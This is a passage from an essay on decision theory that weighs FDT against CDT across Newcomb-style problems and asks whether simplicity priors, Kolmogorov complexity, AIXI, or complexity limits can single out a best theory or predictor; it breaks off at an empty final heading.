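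Another objection is that the third assumption undermines FDT's lead. If the agent can't tell whether she is real or simulated, a follower of CDT should take this into account too. In the simulation, one-boxing *causes* the predictor to fill box B. Suppose she thinks she is simulated with probability p, and she cares about what the real agent gets. One-boxing gains p × $1,000,000 and costs (1 − p) × $1,000, so she should one-box if p is above 1 in 1,001. With one real agent and one simulated agent, p is one half, and one-boxing is worth $499,500 more than two-boxing.

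If that is correct, followers of CDT also get $1 million in Newcomb's problem. They then earn as much as followers of FDT in Revenge and Apology too, because those payoffs depend on what the agent does in Newcomb's problem. The payoffs from the two predictors who pay by name cancel, so FDT has no lead. The commenter who makes this objection concludes that the four assumptions aren't enough to separate CDT from FDT, while admitting that there may be exceptions.

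Bentham's Bulldog rejects this kind of reasoning. He says he knows he isn't a simulated algorithm, because he is conscious and we can stipulate that the algorithm isn't. He adds that a self-interested algorithm would care about itself and not about the person outside. He means this as a criticism of FDT, but it also bears on CDT. In the score table, followers of CDT get only $1,000 in Newcomb's problem, and this result requires them to be sure that they are real or to care only about themselves. Being sure that they are real would contradict the third assumption, but being selfish wouldn't, so the table is consistent if everyone in it is selfish in this way. But then FDT's defenders have to explain why a selfish follower of FDT who might be simulated would give up money for the real agent's benefit.

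### Each theory wins by its own measure

The table scores a theory by the payoffs its followers receive. A commenter under the post makes the common objection that every theory is best by its own definition of expected utility. Another replies that everyone at least agrees about outcomes, since nobody wants to be poor or to die in a desert. This reply doesn't settle Greene's question of whether to compare single choices or whole theories.

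The result depends on how we score the five problems. We could, for example, score them by how much money the agent leaves in the boxes. In Newcomb's problem, a follower of FDT leaves $1,000 in the transparent box and a follower of CDT leaves nothing. Neither leaves anything in the other four problems, so CDT comes out ahead by $1,000 times the weight of Newcomb's problem. Whichever measure we use, the opposite problems cancel and the result depends only on Newcomb's problem, which the two camps already disagreed about. Cancelling the other problems may show that they are irrelevant, but it can't settle that disagreement.

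Bentham's Bulldog makes the same complaint about the claim that FDT gets the most utility. He adds that if we compare plain averages, EDT should get credit in the smoking lesion problem, because people who don't smoke tend to be healthier. But EDT doesn't get that credit if we change only a person's theory, as Greene suggests.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, a post from July 2026, suggests that the two camps are working on different subjects. Decision theory is about which act is rational, while what the post calls commitment theory is about what you should bind yourself to do before you know which situations you will face. The post proposes a "great commitment" to do whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier, and argues that making it is good by definition. People who make this commitment behave like followers of FDT, but they don't have to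 claim that their acts are rational.

This describes the disagreement helpfully and removes much of the conflict over measures. But Schwarz devised Revenge as an objection to committing oneself in advance. He accepts that if you know you are about to face Newcomb's problem and the predictor hasn't made her forecast yet, you should bind yourself to one-boxing if you can. When you don't know which problem you will face, binding yourself to one-box risks losing $1 million, because the problem could be Revenge. The great commitment may be good by definition, but you need weights for these problems before you can use it to decide whether to one-box.

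### The problems people actually meet

Equal weights for Revenge and Apology are reasonable if we know nothing about which is more common. Schwarz similarly appeals to ignorance when he asks who knows whether we are more likely to face Newcomb's problem or Revenge. But we may have evidence about such frequencies, and the weights should then reflect it. Wei Dai, who originated UDT, has doubted whether defining a class of fair problems is useful. He suggests looking instead for the theory with the best trade-offs on the actual distribution of problems that we, or our AIs, can expect to face.

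*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* combines the two approaches. To show that nobody takes far-fetched possibilities seriously elsewhere, it gives the example that everyone else secretly enjoys being tortured and only pretends to hate it. No sane person changes her ethics because of this possibility, and according to the post, the opposite possibility cancels it anyway. But we don't need cancelling here, since we have plenty of evidence that people hate being tortured. Nor do we need it for the post's everyday example, an employer who hires only people she expects to work hard. If such cases count because they are common, then Revenge and Apology should also count according to how common they are, and we have no reason to expect them to be exactly as common as each other.

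The real distribution of problems might help FDT more than symmetry does. A reader of Schwarz's blog argues that people assess each other's characters all the time and give more trust, and more money, to those who wouldn't abuse it. Demons who reward people for grabbing everything are rare. Something like Apology is quite common on this view, since people who hear that you kept a promise to someone else may well treat you better. Schwarz answers that this may depend on assuming that people care only about simple things like money. Real people also care about the other person, their own integrity and their reputation. If an honest person keeps a promise because she would hate to break it, keeping it has the best effects by her own standards, so CDT recommends it too.

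The result also depends on how real predictors make their predictions. MacAskill points out that a predictor could do better than chance just by knowing that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. She wouldn't be running anything like the agent's algorithm, so FDT would treat her forecast as a mere correlation and recommend two-boxing, as CDT does. A commenter under the post makes a similar point about Parfit's driver, who looks at your face and doesn't simulate you. Others think a human driver might still be a good enough model of a human passenger. On MacAskill's reading, the two theories give different recommendations only when the predictor models the agent's reasoning. If that happened in a tenth of real Newcomb problems, FDT's lead would shrink from $999,000 times the total weight of all such problems to $99,900 times that weight.

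Rewards and penalties for following a particular theory are unlikely to balance out in real life either. Bentham's Bulldog jokes that following FDT would lower his utility in the actual world, because the philosophers around him would think him silly. Someone who spends her time with FDT's supporters might benefit from following it instead, so the overall balance depends on whom people spend time with.

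MacAskill concludes that the best theory to follow depends on what the world is like. Yudkowsky and Soares ask which decision theory you would want your daughter to adopt. If she might have a gene that causes cancer, MacAskill would hope she followed EDT, since that would be good news about her genes. If he already knew she didn't have the gene, he would prefer CDT. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would want her to follow any other theory. He also doubts that any of these theories would do best across the problems people actually face. No human brain could carry out their calculations at every moment, so the best procedure would probably be a collection of quick, rough rules. Such a collection might well do better on average than CDT, EDT and FDT, but its success would be very little evidence about which of the three is right.

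Finally, we have to find out what the actual distribution is, and the only evidence comes from problems that people have already faced. DiGiovanni, defending the essay he wrote with Clifton, considers the proposal to judge decision theories by what has worked in the past. Past success is a poor goal in itself, because we care about how well we will do from now on. If past success matters because it predicts future success, the proposal has to assume that Revenge will stay as rare as it has been, even after many people are known to be one-boxers and somebody might profit from exploiting them.

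## Does giving simple problems more weight single out a best theory?

Equal weights work for a list of five problems, but not for a complete list. A commenter under *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* notes that for any theory, one can build a world that punishes its followers. There are infinitely many theories, since one can always add another exception, so there are infinitely many such problems. If each had a weight of one in a billion, a billion and one of them would weigh more than 1 in total, and the same would happen with any other positive weight, given enough problems. Weights that add up to 1 therefore have to favor some problems over others.

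### Shorter descriptions, larger weights

The usual proposal is to favor simple problems, using a measure of simplicity that Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed independently in the 1960s. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a text, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) give an example in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. The phrase "one million ones" completely describes a row of a million ones, while the results of a million coin tosses would probably take about a million bits to describe.

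The program has to run on a *universal machine*, a computer that can run any other computer's programs, given a suitable translator. Choosing a machine amounts to choosing a programming language.

One can also write a decision problem as a program, so problems have a complexity too. The *simplicity prior* gives a problem of K bits a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so each additional bit halves the weight. The weights can't add up to more than 1 if no complete program is the beginning of another. If we fed the machine coin tosses instead of a program, the chance that they started with a particular program of K bits would be 2⁻ᴷ, and they couldn't start with two different programs at once.

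Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, also defend this prior by imagining that an unknown program generated the problem. They argue that it is then more natural to treat all programs alike than all problems alike. The resulting prior favors problems with some structure, but no particular kind of structure. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption behind equal weights absurd for any real situation.

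K depends on the language, but if a translator between two languages takes c bits, the K of any text differs by at most c bits between them. This is the *invariance theorem*, and people who work with Kolmogorov complexity often cite it as a reason not to worry about the choice of language.

### Rewarding and punishing each theory

For each theory T, we can construct two problems. In Reward T, a predictor pays $1 million to followers of T and nothing to anyone else. In Punish T, she pays $1 million to everyone except followers of T. Most of each description is the definition of T, and the two descriptions differ by little more than a "not", so the problems get nearly equal weight. If the weights are exactly equal, the two problems cancel when we compare T with any rival.

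When we compare FDT with CDT, only the pairs for those two theories can affect the result. Followers of FDT and CDT do equally well in the infinitely many pairs for other theories. For example, both get nothing in Reward EDT and $1 million in Punish EDT.

But even adding a "not" makes a description slightly longer. The table shows what can happen if the descriptions of Reward FDT and Punish FDT differ by one bit. It uses invented lengths and assumes that the pair for CDT cancels exactly. The dollar amounts are divided by the weight of Newcomb's problem, so this problem always contributes FDT's usual lead of $999,000.

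| Language | Newcomb's problem | Reward FDT | Punish FDT | Effect of the pair on FDT's lead | FDT's total lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 bits | 71 bits | 70 bits | −$488 | $998,512 |
| B | 60 bits | 51 bits | 50 bits | −$512,000,000 | −$511,001,000 |
| C | 60 bits | 50 bits | 51 bits | $512,000,000 | $512,999,000 |

In language B, Punish FDT is ten bits shorter than Newcomb's problem, so it has 1,024 times the weight. Reward FDT has 512 times the weight of Newcomb's problem. FDT therefore loses $1 million at 512 times the weight of Newcomb's problem, which far exceeds what it gains from Newcomb's problem itself. In general, if Punish FDT is one bit shorter than Reward FDT, FDT leads if Newcomb's problem is no longer than Punish FDT. If Newcomb's problem is even one bit longer than Punish FDT, CDT leads.

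Punish FDT has to define FDT, while Newcomb's problem doesn't have to define any theory, but this doesn't show that language A is typical, because a language can have a built-in word for FDT, just as it can have one for addition. The invariance theorem doesn't make the winner independent of the language either. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that if lengths differ by at most c bits between two languages, the weights differ by a factor of at most 4ᶜ once each language's weights are scaled to add up to 1. No length in the table changes by more than one bit between languages B and C, yet the winner changes.

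One could require a language in which opposites have exactly the same length. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, construct such languages for learning agents that can receive punishments as well as rewards. They take any universal machine and make every program begin with one of two keywords, POS or NEG. After NEG, the machine turns every reward into an equal punishment and vice versa. Each environment then has a reversed version of exactly the same complexity. An agent that ignores its rewards scores zero, because it loses in the reversed environment whatever it gains by luck in the original.

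Applied to decision problems, this trick would cancel a predictor who pays followers of FDT against one who fines them the same amount, but it would not cancel Newcomb's problem. In an honestly described reversal, box A holds a debt of $1,000, and box B holds a debt of $1 million if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only box B. A follower of CDT takes only box B, because leaving box A saves her $1,000 whatever is in box B, so she owes $1 million. A follower of FDT takes both boxes and owes $1,000. FDT therefore does $999,000 better than CDT in the reversed problem, as it does in the original.

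However, a keyword could instead swap the two theories' payoffs. Suppose that after the keyword SWAP, followers of FDT get what followers of CDT would otherwise have got, and vice versa. Every problem then has a twin of the same length in which the theories exchange payoffs. If payoffs have a fixed limit, FDT's and CDT's leads cancel across each pair, and the theories tie overall. This symmetry between the theories therefore cancels FDT's lead in Newcomb's problem, which symmetry between rewards and punishments leaves intact. We can't use simplicity to decide which symmetry the language should have.

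### How much better than chance?

In the search problems of the no-free-lunch theorems, a simplicity prior does make some methods better than others. Suppose one of a million boxes contains a prize. "The prize is in box 1" has a short description however many boxes there are, but most box numbers take about 20 bits to describe. The prior therefore gives more weight to boxes whose numbers have short descriptions, and a searcher does better by starting with those. Everitt and colleagues prove that some methods find the highest value faster than others, on average, whenever the number of points is large enough.

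The advantage is limited, because they also prove that the average number of checks grows in proportion to the number of points, whatever the method. A good method may need far fewer checks than a bad one, but it still has to check some fixed share of the points on average.

The first proof by Everitt and colleagues works for any method a computer can carry out. A short program can run the method on every problem and select one on which the method finds the highest value last. This program consists of the method plus some fixed instructions, so its length doesn't depend on the number of points. However large the search becomes, the method's worst problem keeps at least a fixed share of the total weight. For a method that takes 100 bits to describe, that share could be around 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and they say a limit this small is mainly of theoretical interest.

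Their second proof also covers methods that no computer could carry out. It relies on problems that are simple to describe but still hard to solve. With 1,024 boxes, it takes about 10 bits to locate a single prize, compared with about 1,024 bits to describe a random pattern of full and empty boxes. All the single-prize problems are therefore fairly simple, and together they keep a fixed share of the weight. But by Igel and Toussaint's formula, any method has to open about half the boxes on average to find the prize if all positions are equally likely.

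The first proof is a diagonal argument, and it has a parallel for decision theories. One can describe Skalse's DP(XDT) by describing XDT and adding a fixed set of instructions for filling the boxes. If the instructions take k bits, the description of DP(XDT) is at most k bits longer than that of XDT. The simplicity prior can give almost no weight to the diagonal problem of a complicated theory, but the simpler a theory is, the more weight the prior must give to its diagonal problem.

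The prior helps more with prediction. Lattimore and Hutter consider a long list of items labeled 0 or 1, where the learner sees some of the labels and predicts the rest. With equal weights on all possible lists, every method gets half of its predictions wrong on average. With the simplicity prior, some method does better, at least when the list is long enough and only a fixed number of labels are missing. For example, if every label so far has been 1, the learner should predict 1, because the pattern "all ones" keeps a substantial weight however long the list is, while the weight of each exception shrinks towards zero. Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak", since it doesn't show how much better than chance the learner does.

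Lattimore and Hutter get a stronger result for a method that picks the simplest rule consistent with the labels it is given. Suppose the true rule takes K bits, the list has n items, and the learner is given a small share θ of the labels, chosen at random. If n is large and the items are simple to list, the share of wrong predictions is at most about 2K/(nθ). For a rule of 500 bits, a million items and 10% of the labels, that is 1%, before adding some constants that they put at around 100 to 500 bits each. No program can compute K in general, so real learners have to approximate the method, for instance with ordinary compression software.

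Even this method needs good data. For example, suppose the sixteen four-digit binary numbers from 0000 to 1111 are each labelled with their first digit. A learner given only the first eight labels sees eight zeros. The simplest rule that fits is probably "always 0", which is wrong for all the remaining eight.

### AIXI and the average over all environments

Hutter's AIXI, the idealized agent that Hoang's theorem does not cover, applies the simplicity prior to decisions in general. It starts without knowing which environment it is in, so it gives every computable environment an initial weight of about 2⁻ᴷ. In each round, it acts and then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It revises the weights by the rules of probability as observations arrive, and takes the act with the highest expected total reward, counting later rewards for less.

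AIXI is the best policy on average under its own prior, because it chooses its acts to maximize that average. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds that AIXI doesn't get the highest reward in every individual environment. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) proposes the same weighted average as a definition of machine intelligence. The average depends heavily on the simplest environments. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score comes almost entirely from those with a complexity of 100 bits or less.

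So once we fix a language, giving simpler problems more weight does single out a policy that does best on average. Hutter also proved that AIXI is undominated in the class of all computable environments, but this doesn't favor AIXI over other policies, because Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that *every* policy is undominated in that class, including always pressing the left button.

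For each policy and a given rival, the proof constructs a "buddy" environment in which the policy does better than the rival. Suppose a rival did at least as well as the left-button policy everywhere and better somewhere. The two policies must then differ, so after some history of observations and rewards, the rival presses the right button. The buddy environment reproduces that history, then gives the maximum reward forever if the agent presses the left button and no reward forever if it doesn't. The rival does worse there, which contradicts the assumption. The environment is always computable, even if the policy isn't, because the environment has to store only one finite history and one act.

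The buddy environment responds only to what the agent does, so excluding unfair problems wouldn't remove it. But AIXI, like the searchers in the no-free-lunch theorems, isn't told which problem it faces. Anyone who knew the environment's rule in advance would press the left button, whether she followed CDT, EDT or FDT, so the theorem doesn't show that every decision theory is undominated. The class of environments also excludes some of the problems that divide decision theorists. Its environments can't respond to acts before they happen, so none can contain a predictor who fills transparent boxes according to what the agent will do later.

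### What a bad language can do

Leike and Hutter's other results concern the choice of universal machine. For any policy that a computer can carry out, they construct a universal machine that makes AIXI follow that policy almost regardless of what happens. They call the resulting weights a *dogmatic prior*.

For the left-button policy, the new machine gives a weight of 50% to an environment that behaves like AIXI's usual mixture of environments as long as the agent presses the left button, but gives no reward ever again after a single press of the right button. It gives the usual mixture itself a weight of only 0.5%. AIXI is then about 99% sure that pressing the right button would end all reward. It can't learn otherwise without pressing that button, because the two possibilities produce the same observations until then. Pressing it has an expected value of less than 1% of the maximum reward,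 so AIXI keeps pressing the left button as long as it expects more than 1% from doing so.

Suppose the task is to predict a sequence of zeros and ones, and the policy gets every third digit right. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior also gets a third of the digits right, while somebody guessing at random gets half. The right choice of dogmatic prior can bring AIXI's score, measured with the original machine's weights, arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. Conversely, for any policy that a computer can carry out, even doing nothing, there is a machine whose weights give that policy a score close to the highest possible.

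A different machine makes all policies equally good for an AIXI agent that counts rewards only from its first m rounds. Each program starts with m extra digits, which determine the rounds in which the machine swaps the agent's two available acts. Every pattern of swaps has the same weight, so the agent's expected reward is the same whatever it does. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that prevents AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computing time and program length, from acting at all.

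Leike and Hutter consider these machines unnatural, but it is hard to say exactly what is wrong with them. The dogmatic machine in the example can run any program written for the original machine with only about seven extra bits. One could require short translators in both directions, which would limit how much bias anyone can build into a language. But as Leike and Hutter note, one would first have to choose a reference machine to measure shortness against.

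Exploration partly solves this problem for an agent that keeps acting. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends adding something like Thompson sampling. Leike and Hutter warn that an agent that explores enough to guarantee eventual success, whichever machine is used, must take some actions it considers very likely to be harmful or dangerous. Exploration also doesn't help someone who faces Newcomb's problem only once.

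### Who chooses the language?

The philosopher John Norton argues that a short description is a good guide to the truth only if our language gives truths short descriptions. If he is right, we can justify a preference for simplicity only by assuming that the world is simple in our language. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) replies that we can still justify the preference as a method, relative to the model we have chosen.

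That reply is fairly convincing for prediction, because the data can correct a poor choice of language. When a learner uses Solomonoff's method to predict a computable sequence, changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of errors. But a ranking of decision theories is a single weighted sum, and no later data can correct it. *From AGI to ASI* calls the simplicity prior "not an arbitrary choice", since it follows from mathematical first principles. Those principles may support the formula 2⁻ᴷ, but they don't determine which machine to use for measuring K.

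Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, has doubts even about prediction. He notes that choosing a machine is equivalent to choosing the weights directly. The invariance theorem compares two fixed machines over longer and longer sequences, but if we start with one particular sequence and choose the machines afterwards, the difference in its complexity "can be literally anything". He also questions whether favouring simple patterns contributes to the method's success. Solomonoff's method eventually learns every computable pattern because it gives each one some positive weight, and it would still learn them all if the simple patterns didn't get the most.

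He adds that nobody can use such a method, for a reason Hilary Putnam gave in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, a computer can also generate a sequence that the predictor never learns, by always choosing a next digit that the predictor considers no more than 50% likely. Solomonoff's method avoids this problem only because no computer can run it.

Several people have tried to avoid choosing a machine by hand. In 2010, Markus Müller looked for a stable distribution over machines, based on how easily each can simulate the others, but no such distribution exists. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) puts a prior over machines and averages their predictions. He proves that the possible averages are exactly the priors that single universal machines already give, so averaging over machines still amounts to choosing one.

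*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* suggests that everyone agree on a "Schelling point" machine, one obvious enough that people would choose it without negotiating. They could still write programs in their favorite languages and translate them. This keeps the constants in the paper's theorems small, so the exact choice of machine matters little there. But the choice could matter a lot in a dispute between FDT and CDT, where a single bit can decide the winner and each side can work out which languages favor its theory.

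*Realism about the external world* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for a theory of what observers should expect to see, which is to count only the predictions that hold for every universal machine. Applied to decision theories, this would mean that T beats S only if T leads in every language. Suppose XDT loses $1,000 to a rival on DP(XDT) and never gains more than $1 million on any other problem. We can choose a language that describes DP(XDT) with the single digit 0 and starts every other program with the same eleven digits, the first of which is 1. The rival then gains $500 from DP(XDT), and XDT gains at most $488 from all other problems combined, so the rival leads. If payoffs have a fixed limit, a long enough prefix gives the same result for any loss on any problem, however small. A theory can therefore be sure of not falling behind in any language only if it does at least as well as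 its rival on every problem, which is the dominance requirement again.

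## Does a limit on complexity let a dominant method exist?

A simplicity prior gives complicated problems little weight but doesn't exclude them, and a method that loses on even one of them isn't dominant. A stricter approach excludes every problem whose shortest description is longer than n bits. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs have at most n bits, so only finitely many problems remain, and perhaps one method could handle them all. Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) works out how complicated such a method has to be for prediction.

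### Predicting every simple sequence

Legg considers endless sequences of zeros and ones that a computer can generate. A sequence's complexity is again the length of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor is a program that reads the digits so far and guesses the next one. It *learns to predict* a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on, even if nobody can tell when it has reached that point. Legg allows the predictor as much time, memory and data as it needs.

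No predictor learns every sequence. For any predictor, we can build a sequence it always gets wrong by repeatedly running it on the digits so far, starting with none, and adding the opposite of its guess. For example, suppose a predictor guesses whichever digit has come up more often so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie. Its first guess is 0, so the sequence starts with 1. It then guesses 1, so the next digit is 0, which produces another tie. The sequence continues as 101010..., and the predictor gets every digit of this very simple pattern wrong.

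Putnam used the same method against computable predictors, but Legg also limits how complex the defeating sequence can be. A program for that sequence needs only the predictor and some fixed instructions for reversing its guesses. If those instructions take c bits, the sequence is at most c bits more complex than the predictor. Guessing at random doesn't help the predictor much, since it then does hardly any better than a coin toss.

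But if we consider only sequences with a complexity of at most n, one predictor can learn them all. Some number h of the programs with at most n bits produce digits forever. No general method can compute h, but h is a fixed number, so a predictor with h built in exists. To predict the digit after the first k, it runs all the programs in parallel until h of them have each produced k + 1 digits. It then copies the next digit from the first of these whose output matches the sequence so far. Far enough into the sequence, only the h endless programs produce enough digits, and any that generate a different sequence have already differed from it, so the predictor makes no more mistakes.

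The predictor uses the number h to determine when to stop waiting for programs that will never produce another digit. But writing h down takes up to about 1,021 bits if n is 1,000, and the instructions add a fixed number more.

Legg proves that no predictor can manage with much less. Suppose a predictor with 500 bits could learn every sequence of up to 1,000 bits, and reversing its guesses took 100 bits. The sequence that defeats it would have at most 600 bits, so the predictor should have been able to learn it. In general, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of more than n − c. (A simple predictor can still learn *some* very complicated sequences. Always guessing 0 works on any sequence that ends in nothing but zeros, however disorderly its beginning.)

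Even the predictor with h built in isn't dominant if early mistakes count. Every predictor gets the first digit of either 000… or 111… wrong, so on that sequence it does worse than a predictor that always guesses the repeated digit.

Legg also shows that once n is large enough, no consistent formal system can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. Otherwise, a short program could search through all proofs and print the first predictor proved to do this. The program needs little more than the number n, so the predictor it prints would have a description far shorter than n bits, which is impossible for a predictor this powerful. He estimates that n is large enough at around 1,000.

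A limit on computing time has a very different effect. Legg describes a simple predictor that learns every sequence whose nth digit, for all large enough n, some program can compute in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. After seeing n digits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and predicts the next digit using the first program whose output matches the digits so far. The sequence that defeats this predictor takes too long to compute to be in the class. So a simple method can eventually succeed on a whole class of problems if it has much more computing time than it takes to generate them. An agent doesn't have that advantage when whatever predicts her has as much computing power as she does.

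### From sequences to decision problems

Skalse's problem DP(XDT) does for decision theories what the reversed sequence does for predictors. Describing it takes at most k more bits than describing XDT, where k is fixed. If XDT gives definite recommendations and can be described in n − k bits or fewer, DP(XDT) is within the n-bit limit and a rival theory does better than XDT on it. A dominant theory must therefore take more than n − k bits to describe.

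If the problems are extensional and a computer can calculate their payoffs, a dominant theory exists. Each act has a fixed payoff in each problem, so a theory could list the best act for every problem within the limit. Legg's trick would shorten this list to about n bits by instead storing the number of problems within the limit whose payoffs a computer can finish calculating. The theory could then calculate payoffs until it has finished that many problems, and look up the best act for the one it faces.

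The limit doesn't work without a fairness requirement. The problem "Pay $1 million only to people whose theory takes fewer than 100 bits" is short enough to fall within the limit, and every theory complicated enough to handle the other problems would lose on it. The design of the winning theory also depends heavily on the limit. If we raise the limit n by slightly more than k bits, the theory's own diagonal problem may fall within it, and then we need another theory. A theory tied to the limit in this way is closer to an answer key than to an account of rational choice.

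### A first act that nobody can undo

Legg points out that his results also apply to agents who learn from rewards, because they have to predict which acts will be rewarding. But an agent who has to act while she learns faces a further difficulty that extra complexity can't remove. Her acts can change everything that follows, whereas a wrong guess about a sequence is a single mistake that doesn't affect how the sequence continues.

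Hutter's account of AIXI, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, uses an example called HeavenHell. An agent can go left or right. In one environment, going left in the first round brings a reward of 1 in every round from then on, and going right brings 0 forever. In the other, the rewards for left and right are swapped. The agent doesn't know which environment she is in. The table shows her average reward per round.

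| First act | Left leads to heaven | Right leads to heaven |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 1 |
| Decided by a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both environments need only a few lines of code, so any reasonable limit on complexity allows them. Yet no policy does well in both, not even an uncomputable one. The agent has to choose before she has any evidence about which environment she is in, and by the time she finds out, it is too late to help. An agent following CDT, EDT or FDT would choose correctly if given a true description of the environment in advance, so the example is a problem only for methods that have to learn about the environment.

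*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* suggests counting the wrong first act as a single mistake rather than as the loss of all later rewards, since it would be harsh to blame an agent for a decision she had too little information to get right. By this measure, an agent in hell makes no further mistakes, because she has no better option there. That may be a fair way to judge her reasoning, but she still loses all the later rewards.

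Learning can also be very slow even if the agent can recover from every mistake. If only one of a million buttons ever gives a reward, any policy may need 999,999 wrong presses before it finds the right one, even though it takes only about 20 bits to specify which button that is. Each additional bit doubles the number of buttons the agent may have to try.

### Environments that forgive mistakes

Hutter (2002), in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, asks when an agent can do well in every environment of a class without knowing which one she is in. A policy is *self-optimizing* if, in each environment, its average reward approaches the best possible average as the agent's lifetime grows. The HeavenHell class has no self-optimizing policy.

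Hutter proves that if any policy is self-optimizing in a class of environments, so is a Bayesian policy that gives every environment a positive weight and maximizes the weighted average of the rewards. The proof compares the policies' shortfalls, the amounts by which their average rewards fall below the best possible. Maximizing the weighted average reward minimizes the weighted average shortfall, so no policy has a smaller one than the Bayesian policy. If another policy's shortfall is at most 0.00001 in every environment, the Bayesian policy's weighted average shortfall is also at most 0.00001. In an environment with a weight of one in a thousand, its shortfall can be at most 1,000 times as large, or 0.01. As the other policy's shortfalls approach zero, so do the Bayesian policy's. The weights therefore affect how quickly the agent learns but not whether she eventually succeeds, whereas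 in a ranking of decision theories they can determine the winner.

His main example is a class of *ergodic Markov decision processes*. In a Markov decision process, what the agent sees next depends only on her latest act and what she last saw. The process is ergodic if some policy would keep returning to every state forever, so that no mistake is permanent. An agent with a million rounds could act at random for the first 10,000, use the results to estimate how the environment works, and then follow the best policy for that estimate. Exploring takes up 1% of her rounds, and estimates from 10,000 rounds have errors of around 1%, so her shortfall is around 1% times a constant that depends on the environment.

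This class has no limit on complexity, while HeavenHell contains two very simple environments. For an agent who has to learn, being able to recover from her mistakes matters much more than a limit on complexity.

Many computable environments don't allow recovery, so no policy is self-optimizing in all of them. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, therefore use a more lenient standard, which compares the agent's future rewards with the most anyone could get from her current position. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap shrinks to zero in every environment. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap only shrinks to zero on average over time, which allows serious mistakes as long as they become rare. Every policy meets both standards in HeavenHell, because an agent in hell is doing as well as she still can. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge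 this drawback and think it is probably unavoidable.

Even so, they prove that no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments, provided a computer can calculate how much the agent discounts later rewards. Suppose each reward counts 1% less than the one before, going up always pays 0.5, and going down pays nothing. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must eventually stop making runs of 29 downward moves, because she would lose over a quarter of her discounted future rewards each time. Now imagine a second environment that is identical until she has given up such runs, after which going down pays 1 from the 29th time in a row onward. Always going down would then be worth about 0.75, but she never discovers this and keeps getting at most 0.5.

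The weak standard allows her to keep exploring, but Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy a computer can carry out meets it either. An environment can run the policy and give a reward of 1 only when the agent does something else, so an agent that follows the policy never gets a reward. One policy that no computer can carry out does meet the weak standard if each reward counts a fixed percentage less than the one before. It explores at random in longer and longer bursts that become rarer over time. But some agents look further ahead as they get older, and for one such way of discounting, no policy, computable or not, meets the weak standard.

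The environment that defeats a computable policy is only about as complex as the policy. A limit on complexity can therefore exclude that environment if the policy is complex enough, as with Legg's predictors. Lattimore and Hutter add that most of the world doesn't seem to be adversarial, but if the environment is itself a learning agent, the two agents could endlessly grow more complex to outdo each other.

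A limit on complexity also makes the class of environments finite, and *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) shows that an optimistic agent succeeds in any finite class. The agent acts as if it were in the most rewarding environment that still fits its observations. If the environments are deterministic, it either gets the reward it expected or sees something that rules out that environment, which can happen only finitely many times. Bayesian agents sometimes fail even in finite classes because they don't explore enough.

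An agent can also do better by randomizing. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent who meets the strong standard in all computable environments, including those that involve chance, if she looks only a limited number of rounds ahead. She is more likely to explore when she expects to learn more from it. The negative result from 2011 doesn't apply to her because it covers only policies that don't randomize. Her chance of exploring can approach zero without her ever stopping completely. But she too may have entered hell while exploring.

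### First work out what kind of problem it is

Wei Dai proposed the combined theory mentioned earlier, in which an agent works out whether she faces a problem like Agent Simulates Predictor and then uses whichever theory suits that problem.

An agent can use a meta-theory to choose a decision theory for each kind of problem if she can recognize the kind before she acts and recognizing it doesn't affect her payoff. For example, a meta-theory that used EDT for Newcomb's problem and CDT for the smoking lesion would get $990,000 and $501,000, the same as FDT. In Agent Simulates Predictor, however, her test for recognizing the problem would also have to be simple enough for the weak predictor to follow.

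An agent may also have to act before she can run any test. Suppose she faces Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor today, and tomorrow somebody will offer her two more boxes and reward her either for having one-boxed (Apology) or for having two-boxed (Revenge). One-boxing today is better if she will face Apology, but two-boxing today earns her $1,000 more over the two days if she will face Revenge. The meta-theory gives good advice for both cases, but she learns which case she is in only after she has chosen.

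The meta-theory also has its own diagonal problem. Adding advice for that problem creates a new meta-theory with a diagonal problem of its own, as with XDT and XDT+. Each addition makes the meta-theory longer, as we would expect from Legg's results.

These objections show that a meta-theory can't dominate, but Dai argued only that a theory can do well on Agent Simulates Predictor without doing badly elsewhere. He seems right about that if the agent can easily tell the two kinds of problem apart.

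### Following advice that keeps its promises

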